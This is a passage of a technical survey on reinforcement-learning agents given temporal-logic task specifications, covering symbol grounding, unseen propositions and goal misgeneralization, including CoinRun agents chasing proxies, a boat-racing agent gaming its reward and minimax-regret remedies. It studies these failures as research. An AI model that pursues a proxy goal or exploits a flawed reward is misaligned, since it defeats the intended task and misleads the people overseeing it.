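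The task in the last row is to reach one region and stay there forever, so a successful agent should be in an accepting state at nearly every step after it arrives. GenZ-LTL never touched a forbidden region but averaged only one accepting visit per episode, so a low violation rate isn't enough to show success. None of the three agents kept the gripper in place, although DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL stayed in the right zone for thousands of steps on the same formulas in ZoneEnv.

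### Several robots with policies trained for one

Guo and colleagues also gave several robots in ZoneEnv a joint formula, using policies trained for a single robot. A central program builds the automaton, chooses its shortest path to acceptance and gives each robot its part of the current subgoal. The simulation ignores collisions.

When each robot had its own separate task, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 80% of episodes, DeepLTL in 63% and GCRL-LTL in 60%. If two robots worked independently, each at its in-distribution success rate, the rates would be about 96%, 71% and 72%. Part of the gap may come from the shortest path, which can impose an order on the robots' goals that the formula doesn't require.

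Cooperative tasks, such as "both robots must be in blue at the same time", were harder. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of episodes, DeepLTL in 51% and GCRL-LTL in 44%. At most 4% of episodes ended in violations, but 30% to 52% ran out of time. A robot that arrives first has to wait for the other, and the training tasks did not include this skill, so interpreting the formula better would not help.

On tasks that combined individual and joint goals, the success rates were 80% for GenZ-LTL, 63% for GCRL-LTL and 57% for DeepLTL. Guo and colleagues point out that some joint tasks would require the robots to communicate, which these methods don't support.

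### Harder environments with familiar formulas

In the remaining tests, Guo and colleagues used only in-distribution formulas and changed the environment. Success rates fell and violation rates rose with more complex robots, camera images, a limited view of the grid and moving zones. The same happened when the specification applied to the whole robot arm, not just the gripper.

The formulas stayed the same, so these drops come from perception and control. Limited vision is especially hard for these agents because their policy networks have no memory. When zones move, a forbidden zone can drift onto a robot that is standing still.

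ZoneEnv and the arm environment also use the same ten formulas, so their results can be compared directly. On the five-goal formulas, DeepLTL succeeded in 71% of episodes in ZoneEnv and 95% with the arm. Its failures in ZoneEnv therefore have more to do with controlling the robot than with interpreting the formulas. LTL2Action succeeded in 4% of episodes in ZoneEnv and 0% with the arm.

Guo and colleagues did not test the longer formulas in the harder environments. The drops in success from each might add up, or a robot that walks badly might fail almost every five-goal task.

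### How far the results reach

With only five formulas per group, the results depend heavily on which formulas the researchers chose. One in-distribution formula is also a weaker test than it appears:

¬(c ∨ d) U ((¬e U l) ∧ F g).

The part of the formula after the first U can already be true at the first step, in which case the apparent instruction to avoid c and d at first never applies. The trace {c}, {l}, {g} satisfies the formula even though the agent starts by touching c. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their set of specifications is limited and that current methods might fail on others.

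The design of the benchmark also suits GenZ-LTL. Every environment divides its observations into a part that depends on the propositions and a part that doesn't, which is one of the conditions for GenZ-LTL's observation reduction. None of the environments has a feature like the vanishing green zones of ZoneEnv-NM, where GenZ-LTL often failed. The benchmark tests GenZ-LTL only when the order of free choices matters little, and its near-perfect results show that it is reliable under that condition.

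All the tests use coloured zones or letters, and the monitor receives the exact set of true propositions from the simulator at every step. Even when the policy has to interpret camera images, the monitor gets error-free information about whether the robot has reached the blue zone. A real robot would have to detect this itself.

The scores also don't show what an agent did when it failed. In the 76% of episodes in which LTL2Action ran out of time, it might have completed four of the five goals or carried out some other task. The section "When an explicit specification determines the goal in new situations" discusses how to tell such cases apart.

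The benchmark's simulator already reports the true propositions at each step, so researchers could investigate this by recording how far the automaton advanced before each failure. They could also give an agent different formulas in the same layout and compare the traces. If the traces are the same, the agent is ignoring the formula. If they differ but satisfy neither formula, the agent is responding to the specification without following it.

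## Linking propositions to observations

In the experiments so far, the simulator gave the monitors the exact set of true propositions. A robot with a camera has to work out from images what its symbols refer to. The monitor must detect whether the robot is in the blue zone so that it can update the task, and the policy must recognize where a blue zone is so that it can steer there. LTL2Action and most of its successors learn only the steering from rewards.

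### How one false detection changes the task

Consider a robot on a grid with eggs, apples, doors and lava. It has to reach an egg and then a door without touching lava:

φ = ¬lava U (egg ∧ (¬lava U door)).

At step 1, the detector mistakes an apple for an egg. The table compares what really remains of the task with the monitor's record.

| Step | True label | Detected label | What really remains | Monitor's record |
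|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ | φ | φ |
| 1 | {apple} | {egg} | φ | ¬lava U door |
| 2 | ∅ | ∅ | φ | ¬lava U door |
| 3 | {door} | {door} | φ | true |

The monitor records the task as complete, although the robot never reached an egg. The progression is correct, since the detected trace ∅, {egg}, ∅, {door} satisfies φ. The record never looks unusual either, because ¬lava U door is an ordinary task that the policy has practised and the robot carries it out competently. Later correct detections can't repair the error, because progression never restores a condition it has deleted.

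Missing an egg does less damage than falsely detecting one, because the task still requires an egg and the robot can still find one that the detector recognizes. For prohibitions, a missed detection is more dangerous, because the robot can touch lava without the monitor recording a violation. A false detection of lava makes the formula false, so the monitor marks the task as failed even though the robot could still complete it.

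Small error rates add up over an episode. If the detector wrongly reports an egg with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of other steps, the chance of at least one false report in 75 steps (LetterWorld's time limit) is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53%.

### Keeping probabilities instead of a single record

A monitor can avoid committing to doubtful detections by recording how likely each stage of the task is. Let bₜ(u) be the probability that the reward machine is in state u after step t, and let pₜ(ℓ) be the detector's probability for the label ℓ. The update is

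bₜ(u′) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u) pₜ(ℓ), summed over all u and ℓ with δ(u, ℓ) = u′.

If the apple looks like an egg with probability 0.3, the monitor moves 30% of its belief to "egg done". A policy that receives these probabilities can learn to look for an object that is more likely to be an egg before it goes to the door.

This update treats every image as independent evidence. If the robot stands on the doubtful object for ten steps, its belief that it has reached an egg rises to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, although ten nearly identical images contain little more information than one.

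Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe this pitfall in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. They treat the problem as partially observable and compare three monitors. One commits to the most likely label at each step, another uses the update above, and the third is a network that predicts the reward machine's state from the whole history of observations. The network can learn that repeated views of the same object add little information, and it was the most reliable of the three. Their agents learn one reward machine at a time, so the experiments don't test unseen specifications. They also start from a noisy detector. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* says that a 2022 forerunner of their work doesn't try to learn the link between symbols and observations.

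### Learning the symbols from rewards

The agent in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* receives a formula and raw images, but no labels. It combines LTL2Action with a symbol grounder, a network that turns each image into probabilities over the propositions. The method assumes that exactly one proposition holds at each step, so an empty square needs its own symbol. Giving every combination of propositions its own symbol would remove this assumption, but the number of symbols would grow exponentially.

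While the agent acts, the monitor progresses the formula using only the most likely symbol. A wrong symbol therefore corrupts the formula, as in the apple example.

The grounder trains alongside the policy, on the same episodes. It can't learn through progression, which works only with definite symbols and so provides no gradient. The method instead uses a neural reward machine, a form of the automaton that accepts probabilities. This machine updates its belief over states with the formula for bₜ given earlier and predicts the usual reward of +1, −1 or 0. The specification fixes the machine's transitions, so training adjusts only the grounder, until the predicted rewards match those the agent received.

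Suppose the formula is F door, and the grounder gives "door" a probability of 0.2 in the first image and 0.5 in the second. The machine then predicts a 0.2 probability that the task is complete after the first image and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after the second. If the agent received rewards of 0 and then +1, training lowers the 0.2 and raises the 0.5, so the grounder learns to recognize a robot at a door even though neither image is labeled.

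Each episode reveals less about individual images when the formula is longer. Under F(egg ∧ F door), a final reward of +1 shows that the last image contains a door and that an earlier image contained an egg, but not which earlier image. The grounder has to learn that from other episodes. A violation is more informative, because a reward of −1 shows that the robot has just touched the forbidden object. The grounder did learn faster and more consistently on tasks that included an object to avoid.

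The method stores episodes with a non-zero reward, along with episodes in which the monitor's formula became true or false but the reward stayed at 0. In the second kind, the monitor's result doesn't match the reward, so at least one symbol must have been wrong. The robot that mistook an apple for an egg would produce such an episode. This error can be detected during training by comparing the robot's record with the reward, but it goes unnoticed after training because the robot no longer receives a reward.

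The environment computes these rewards with the true labelling function. The method therefore still needs correct supervision during training, but only a verdict when the robot completes or violates the task. A person watching the robot could provide that without building a detector for any symbol.

### Results against a perfect labeller

The experiments use a 7×7 grid and FlatWorld. The grid contains five kinds of object, each on two squares, and the agent sees the grid as a small colour image centred on its own position. FlatWorld's coloured zones don't overlap in this version. Both environments shuffle the layout in every episode. Training uses a fixed set of 10,000 formulas, because converting formulas to automata during training would take too long.

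The table compares the learned symbols with true symbols and with Kuo and colleagues' tree-shaped network, which also needs no labelling function. Each cell gives the average total reward on formulas of familiar size, deeper formulas, and formulas with more conjuncts. The avoidance tasks forbid one object for the whole episode.

| Environment and tasks | Learned symbols | True symbols | Tree-shaped network |
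|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, partial order | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.95, 0.43, 0.84 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.99, 0.77, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.75, 0.96 | 0.03, −0.02, −0.01 |
| FlatWorld, partial order | 1.00, 0.99, 0.93 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.98 | 0.90, 0.81, 0.14 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | −0.01, −0.21, −0.19 | 0.00, −0.18, −0.15 | −0.01, −0.25, −0.30 |

In the grid, learning the symbols took little training, as the grounder converged within a million steps, or 5% of the run. Performance on deeper avoidance formulas fell just as far when the agent was given the true symbols, so detection errors don't explain that drop. The tree-shaped network's low scores may be due more to its lack of a monitor than to poor symbol recognition.

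Detection is harder in FlatWorld, where a robot just outside a zone looks much like one just inside it. On partially ordered tasks, the grounder's accuracy was between 95% and 100%. The discounted returns on familiar formulas correspond to episodes of about eight steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a wrong symbol, about a third of these episodes would contain an error, yet the agent completed 99.9% of them. Most errors must therefore have been harmless or easy to correct, for example by driving a little further into the zone. Detection errors reduced success most clearly when the agent had to complete two sequences instead of one. It succeeded in 93% of those episodes, compared with 98% when it was given the true symbols.

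All the agents failed the avoidance tasks in FlatWorld, including the one given the true symbols. The grounder still reached over 95% accuracy there, so an agent can recognize the propositions in its task and be unable to carry the task out.

### Which ambiguities more formulas can resolve

An agent can learn what a symbol means from rewards only if misreading the symbol would lead it to predict different rewards. If the agent's only training formula is F egg ∧ F apple, a grounder that labels eggs as apples and apples as eggs would still predict every reward correctly, because swapping the two names leaves the formula's meaning unchanged. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. The mistake would cause failures only on a new formula, such as F(egg ∧ F door).

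Adding F egg to the training set removes this ambiguity, because the swapped grounder would predict a reward at the apple. More generally, swapped names can go undetected only if the swap doesn't change the meaning of any training formula. Thousands of varied formulas over five symbols rule out every such swap, if the agent completes or breaks enough of them to receive rewards.

The experiments fit this explanation. Earlier work with neural reward machines trained on single tasks and relied on denser rewards to avoid shortcuts, whereas sparse rewards were enough when training on many tasks. But *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* does not vary the number of training formulas while holding everything else fixed, so we don't know how many the grounder needs.

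More formulas don't help when two features of the observations always occur together. If the grid's layout never changed, "egg" could mean an egg or a particular position on the grid, and every formula would give the same rewards under both readings. Only new layouts separate them, which is one reason why the experiments shuffle the objects. Every egg has the same picture in training and testing, however, so the results don't show whether the grounder would recognize an egg that looked different. (The section "When an explicit specification determines the goal in new situations" returns to propositions that always coincide in training.)

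The grounder must also learn the edges of zones in FlatWorld from observations, because a formula that mentions "blue" does not specify where the blue zone ends. The grounder needs episodes in which the robot stops just short of the edge as well as episodes in which the robot crosses it.

### Training the detectors before the tasks

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), Li, Klassen and colleagues train proposition detectors directly on recorded trajectories labelled with the propositions that are true. The detectors can then compute rewards for any reward machine built from those propositions, so an agent can practise a new task without further labels. In tests on an image-based grid and a simulated robot arm, agents learned behaviours absent from the recordings.

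Labels for individual propositions rule out a swap of eggs and apples, so the method doesn't have to rely on a varied set of formulas. A detector can still respond to the wrong feature if the recordings always show that feature together with the proposition. Reinforcement learning might make such errors more frequent, because an agent that earns reward from a detector has an incentive to find situations where the detector fires wrongly.

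The method generalizes the reward to unseen specifications, but the agent still has to train on each one. Cloete and colleagues therefore group it with methods that generally produce policies for a single task.

### Propositions the policy has never met

A policy can also fail because it doesn't recognize a symbol in its task, even if the monitor detects that symbol perfectly. With one-hot codes, training adjusts a symbol's weights only when that symbol occurs in a task, so the weights for a held-out symbol keep their random starting values. If each shade of colour has its own symbol, training on one shade of red teaches the network nothing about the symbol for a nearly identical shade.

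PlatoLTL, the agent developed by Cloete and colleagues, instead describes a proposition by a predicate and its parameters. "In a zone of this colour" is a predicate whose parameters are amounts of red, green and blue. The agent encodes the task in these steps:

1. It looks up a learned vector for the predicate.
2. A small network for that predicate turns the parameters into a second vector.
3. Another small network for the predicate combines the two vectors into one for the proposition.
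4. A graph network combines the propositions into Boolean conditions to reach and avoid, and a GRU reads the resulting sequence of subgoals, as in DeepLTL.

All colours share the networks in steps 2 and 3, so practice with one shade also changes how the agent responds to similar shades.

Cloete and colleagues held out propositions from training in two environments. RGBZoneEnv is a version of ZoneEnv in which zones can have any colour, and the robot's lidar returns the distance and colour of the nearest zone in each direction. PlatoLTL trained on 1,331 colours and was tested on 1,000 others. In FalloutWorld, an agent has to reach given grid coordinates without exceeding a radiation exposure limit. PlatoLTL trained on 228 propositions in this environment and was tested on 226 unseen ones.

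The table shows success rates averaged over eight finite-horizon formulas in RGBZoneEnv and six in FalloutWorld. LTL-GNN is the earlier version of StructLTL that used a graph network.

| Environment | DeepLTL, training symbols | LTL-GNN, training symbols | PlatoLTL, training symbols | PlatoLTL, unseen symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGBZoneEnv | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| FalloutWorld | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

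PlatoLTL did as well with unseen symbols as with those used in training. In RGBZoneEnv, the 11³ training colours and 10³ unseen colours would be consistent with a regular grid of training colours with the unseen ones in the gaps. If Cloete and colleagues chose them that way, the test measures interpolation between familiar colours rather than extrapolation beyond them.

The other two agents, DeepLTL and LTL-GNN, scored lower even on symbols they had seen in training, mostly because they learn slowly when they have to learn each symbol separately. Cloete and colleagues found that all three agents perform similarly once training has converged, but that DeepLTL and LTL-GNN would need impractically long training when there are many propositions. Neither generalized to unseen symbols.

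Giving the agent the parameters isn't enough. In another comparison, DeepLTL and LTL-GNN received the parameters as extra numbers in their observations. In XYZEnv, where the agent has to visit arbitrary points in three-dimensional space, each succeeded in about 11% of episodes, compared with 95% for PlatoLTL. These agents had to discover which extra numbers belonged to which symbol in the task, and they rarely received a reward they could learn from. In RGBZoneEnv, where the reward is always at one of the coloured zones, DeepLTL reached 91% with the same extra numbers, compared with 98% for PlatoLTL.

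A later version of the work adds the same encoding to StructLTL and LTL2Action, so the idea isn't tied to one agent's design. However, it requires a known set of predicates. If training included only colours, a task that mentioned "holding a crate" would use a predicate with no trained vector or networks, and the policy would handle it no better than a new one-hot code. The parameters must also correspond to something the agent can observe. In RGBZoneEnv, the lidar returns the same kind of colour values that appear in the task, so the policy only has to learn to match them.

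PlatoLTL's monitor receives correct labels even for unseen propositions. A simulator can easily check whether a zone has a given colour. A physical robot would need a detector that takes a proposition's parameters as input and works for values that were not in its training data. The symbol grounder trained from rewards can't do this, because it chooses from a fixed list of symbols. Neither set of experiments combines learned detection with unseen propositions, so they don't show how often a robot would track the wrong task when it has to recognize a new symbol.

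## Goal misgeneralization in policies trained without a specification

A robot that mistakes an apple for an egg does the wrong task because its monitor no longer tracks the right one. A policy without a monitor or formula can also competently do the wrong task. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward shapes the policy during training, but the policy receives only observations, which don't state the task. It may therefore learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward in training.

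The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right end. When tested on levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

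### A definition, and two failures that resemble it

Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for cases where an agent trained on a reward R still acts capably in a new environment but earns little of R, apparently because it is optimizing a different reward R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. In CoinRun, R rewards reaching the coin and R′ rewards moving right.

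Two other failures can look similar.

| Failure | Behaviour in the new situation | Score on the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Competent pursuit of another goal | Low |
| Capability failure | Incompetent, for example getting stuck | Low |
| Wrongly specified reward | Competent pursuit of the reward as written | High |

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a wrongly specified reward in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race but rewarded it for hitting targets. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocked over three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more than human players on average. It did what its reward encouraged, unlike the CoinRun agent, which ran past the only thing that earned it any reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur together, when an imperfect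 reward also generalizes badly.

Capability failures and wrong goals need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with learned models of the world and the reward. Improving the world model should reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

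Researchers don't always distinguish goal misgeneralization from capability failure in the same way. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy that solved its training grid, but its readable decision tree showed that it had not captured the task. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck fits the definition of a capability failure better.

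To make "appears to optimize" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ. One treats the policy as an agent that pursues some reward R. The other treats it as a device d, a fixed rule from observations to actions:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent(τ) is greater than p_device(τ) on average over its trajectories.

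They checked this definition on a 20×20 grid with scripted trajectories. The calculated probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999 for direct routes to the goal's former location and 0.07 for mostly random wandering. This confirms that the definition separates clear cases, but the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify how low a "low" reward must be. In practice, researchers identify goal misgeneralization by watching what the agent does and looking for a goal that explains it.

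### Which wrong goal?

The CoinRun agent's behaviour is better described as "move right" than as "go to the end of the level" or "go to the wall that the coin was always next to". To test what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

The training method uses two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the behaviour.

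In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always placed a piece of cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. In another maze, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and the test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. In 102 trials where the red line didn't block its way, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward was consistent with seeking either yellow objects or lines, so this behaviour is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

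In the game of keys and chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test levels reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

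Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for such failures. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, since otherwise it may memorize a sequence of moves and fail because it lacks those skills. There must also be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not later. These conditions don't guarantee a failure. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback. Collecting keys gives more frequent feedback than opening chests, because the agent picks up a key before each chest it opens.

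### Moving the coin in a few training levels

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the proxy fails. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and that doing so in more levels reduced it further.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. Their original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it seems to have reached coins only by running into them. An agent trained with coins placed throughout the rightmost 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

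A little variety in training isn't always enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner of the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

### When the reward is correct and the learned goal is not

In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*, Shah and colleagues use "specification" to mean the function that scores the policy during training, such as a reward function, rather than a formula that the policy receives as input. The title therefore isn't a claim about agents such as LTL2Action.

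Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further training would make it do so. The definition doesn't require the network to contain a representation of a goal.

In the Monster Gridworld of Shah and colleagues, an agent earns +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Some agents were trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are almost always present and shields are valuable, and then run for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, these agents kept collecting shields and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced monster-free stretches and switched to apples. The short episodes did contain evidence about the true goal, since agents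 earned rewards for apples and never for shields, but a policy that overvalued shields still did well enough in training.

In another environment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know in advance. During training, an expert robot sometimes showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, collected repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy. Its observations included the reward it had just received, which gave it enough information to stop following. When Shah and colleagues instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure that did much less harm.

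The Tree Gridworld has no separate test environment. The agent learns continuously and earns +1 for each tree it chops. New trees appear with a probability of about 0.29 per step when nine trees remain, 0.09 when one remains, and one in a million when none do. While the agent is unskilled, chopping faster always increases its reward. Once it becomes skilled, it destroys all the trees and gets almost no reward for a long time before it learns to leave some standing. One could also describe this as a learner that hasn't finished learning, but it does show that an agent's own progress can create the unfamiliar situation in which its goal fails.

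In one case that involved no reinforcement learning, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. Although the prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all values were known, Gopher responded to "6 + 2" with "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, and they point out that such examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

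### Goals that tie in training

In all these examples, at least two goals earn the same or nearly the same reward during training, so the reward can't determine which one the policy will pursue elsewhere. For the exact case, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between the objectives U and Ũ if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. A training method that may return any policy optimal in training may then return one that pursues Ũ in a new situation, even if Ũ calls for behaviour there that is very bad by the standard of U.

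The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the training method doesn't discriminate between optimal policies. Such a method can select the wrong one. Real training methods do discriminate, because a network's architecture, its starting weights and the training algorithm make some policies easier to find than others, a tendency known as inductive bias. An ambiguous environment therefore makes the failure possible, and the inductive bias determines how likely it is.

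In CoinRun with a fixed coin, the intended policy and the misgeneralized one earn almost the same training reward. Their rewards are less closely matched in Monster Gridworld, but goal misgeneralization can still occur there because training doesn't find a perfect policy and may stop at one that loses a little reward in rare situations.

### Why average reward permits the failure

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this argument into a theorem. Each environment consists of many levels θ, such as mazes with different layouts. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They divide levels according to what happens if an agent pursues a proxy goal perfectly:

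- In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- In a C-distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than C.

If the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy is to reach the corner, a maze with cheese in the corner does not distinguish between the two goals. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment.

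A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels in training and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it may accept this one. In deployment, the policy can lose more than βC on average. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, it could be within 0.01 of the best possible return in training and lose more than 0.9 in deployment.

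Reducing ε helps only if α is above zero. When the proxy never fails in training, even a policy with the highest possible average return may pursue the proxy.

### Minimax regret

The alternative is to train for the worst case. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the same level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

The minimax regret objective looks for the policy whose average regret is smallest under the distribution of levels Λ that is worst for it:

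min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ).

In a hypothetical game, an adversary chooses the levels. If the mouse runs to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, the adversary keeps moving the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to follow it, no matter how rare such mazes were originally.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can observe the whole level. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the minimum of the objective is 0. Any policy within ε of that minimum is therefore guaranteed an average regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the numerical example above, such a policy would lose at most 0.01 instead of more than 0.9.

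Choosing training levels with the highest regret works better than choosing those with the lowest return. If walls completely enclose the cheese, every policy earns 0, and an adversary that minimizes return could choose that maze forever while the agent learns nothing. The regret in such a maze is 0, so an adversary that maximizes regret does not choose it.

The guarantee depends on two demanding assumptions: the adversary can generate the levels that reveal the proxy, and the reward is correct in those levels. The designers don't need to know the proxy or which levels reveal it. The reward assumption may fail in practice, because designers are most likely to write a wrong reward for unusual situations they didn't think about.

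### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives in small mazes. The agent had to reach cheese that was usually in a corner, reach cheese that was usually on a dish, or open chests with keys. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also ran tests without any.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralization in the corner and key environments unless at least about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish environment, 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

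They compared this with two methods that approximate minimax regret. Prioritized level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also edits the stored levels to create similar ones. In the corner environment, both methods prevented the failure with 1% distinguishing levels, and some versions did so with fewer.

Estimating regret is hard because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in a given level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an "oracle" that calculates the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is feasible only because the environments are simple. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was a distinguishing level.

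With the practical estimator, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key environment. An agent that rarely opens many chests by chance never records a high return in a level where keys are plentiful, so its estimated regret there stays low and the adversary neglects these distinguishing levels. When training contained no distinguishing levels, the methods failed unless the edits could create some.

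These results support minimax regret as an objective more than they support the current algorithms. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments and instead selects levels that the agent solves only some of the time. It is unclear whether this also exposes wrong goals, because an agent that always ignores the cheese may never solve the levels that would correct it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a regret estimate that identifies challenging levels better than earlier estimates. This might help, although a level can be challenging without distinguishing the true goal from a proxy.

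### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Minimax regret is meant to remove ties between goals. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) investigates how a learner resolves them. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them to reach a different object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

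The agents could have behaved erratically, since nothing in training determined how they should choose. But their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(score(B) − score(A))).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest, compared with 50% for guessing.

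Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour, whereas colour had more influence in Langosco and colleagues' experiment with the yellow gem. Both experiments used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm, so a rule such as "these networks prefer shape" is not enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to favour it more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would be expected to value redness more, and the ring shape less, than if the first goal had not been red.

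Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It has 57 adjustable numbers, shared across 298 agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. In the simplest case, training on an object with features φ gives another object, with features φ′, a value proportional to

(φ′ · Kφ) / (φ · Kφ),

where φ and φ′ are lists of ones and zeros for each colour and shape, and the matrix K measures how similar the network treats those features as being. An object that shares a highly weighted feature with the training goal therefore gets a high value. A version of the model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two.

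Many of the test mazes contained neither of an agent's training goals, so there was no right choice. The experiment therefore measures how goals generalize rather than how often they generalize wrongly. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one kind of network, and tested them only in mazes. Predicting the goals of a new kind of agent would require refitting the model to agents of that kind.

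## When an explicit specification determines the goal in new situations

The CoinRun agent had to infer its goal from rewards that were consistent with both getting the coin and reaching the end of the level. The same ambiguity can arise for an agent that receives the formula F coin. Although the formula names the coin, the agent still has to learn from rewards how to respond to the symbol "coin". Whether the formula determines the agent's goal in a new situation therefore depends on which parts of the agent are learned.

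### What is built in and what training has to settle

| Part of the agent | Built in | Left to training |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Which traces satisfy the formula | Nothing |
| Labels | The true propositions, if a simulator supplies them | The detectors, if the agent has only camera images |
| Monitor | The update of what remains of the task | Nothing, except when to take a jump in an automaton |
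| Choice of subgoal | The subgoals that can lead to success | The value estimates that rank them |
| Subgoal policy | The subgoal it receives as input | What the symbols refer to, and how to reach or avoid those things |

With correct labels, the monitor correctly determines whether any trajectory in any environment satisfies the specification, but neither the monitor nor the specification chooses actions. Goal misgeneralization can therefore come only from the learned parts. A poor value estimate usually makes the agent attempt the right task by a bad route. The subgoal policy is the greater risk because it might competently carry out a different subgoal from the one it receives.

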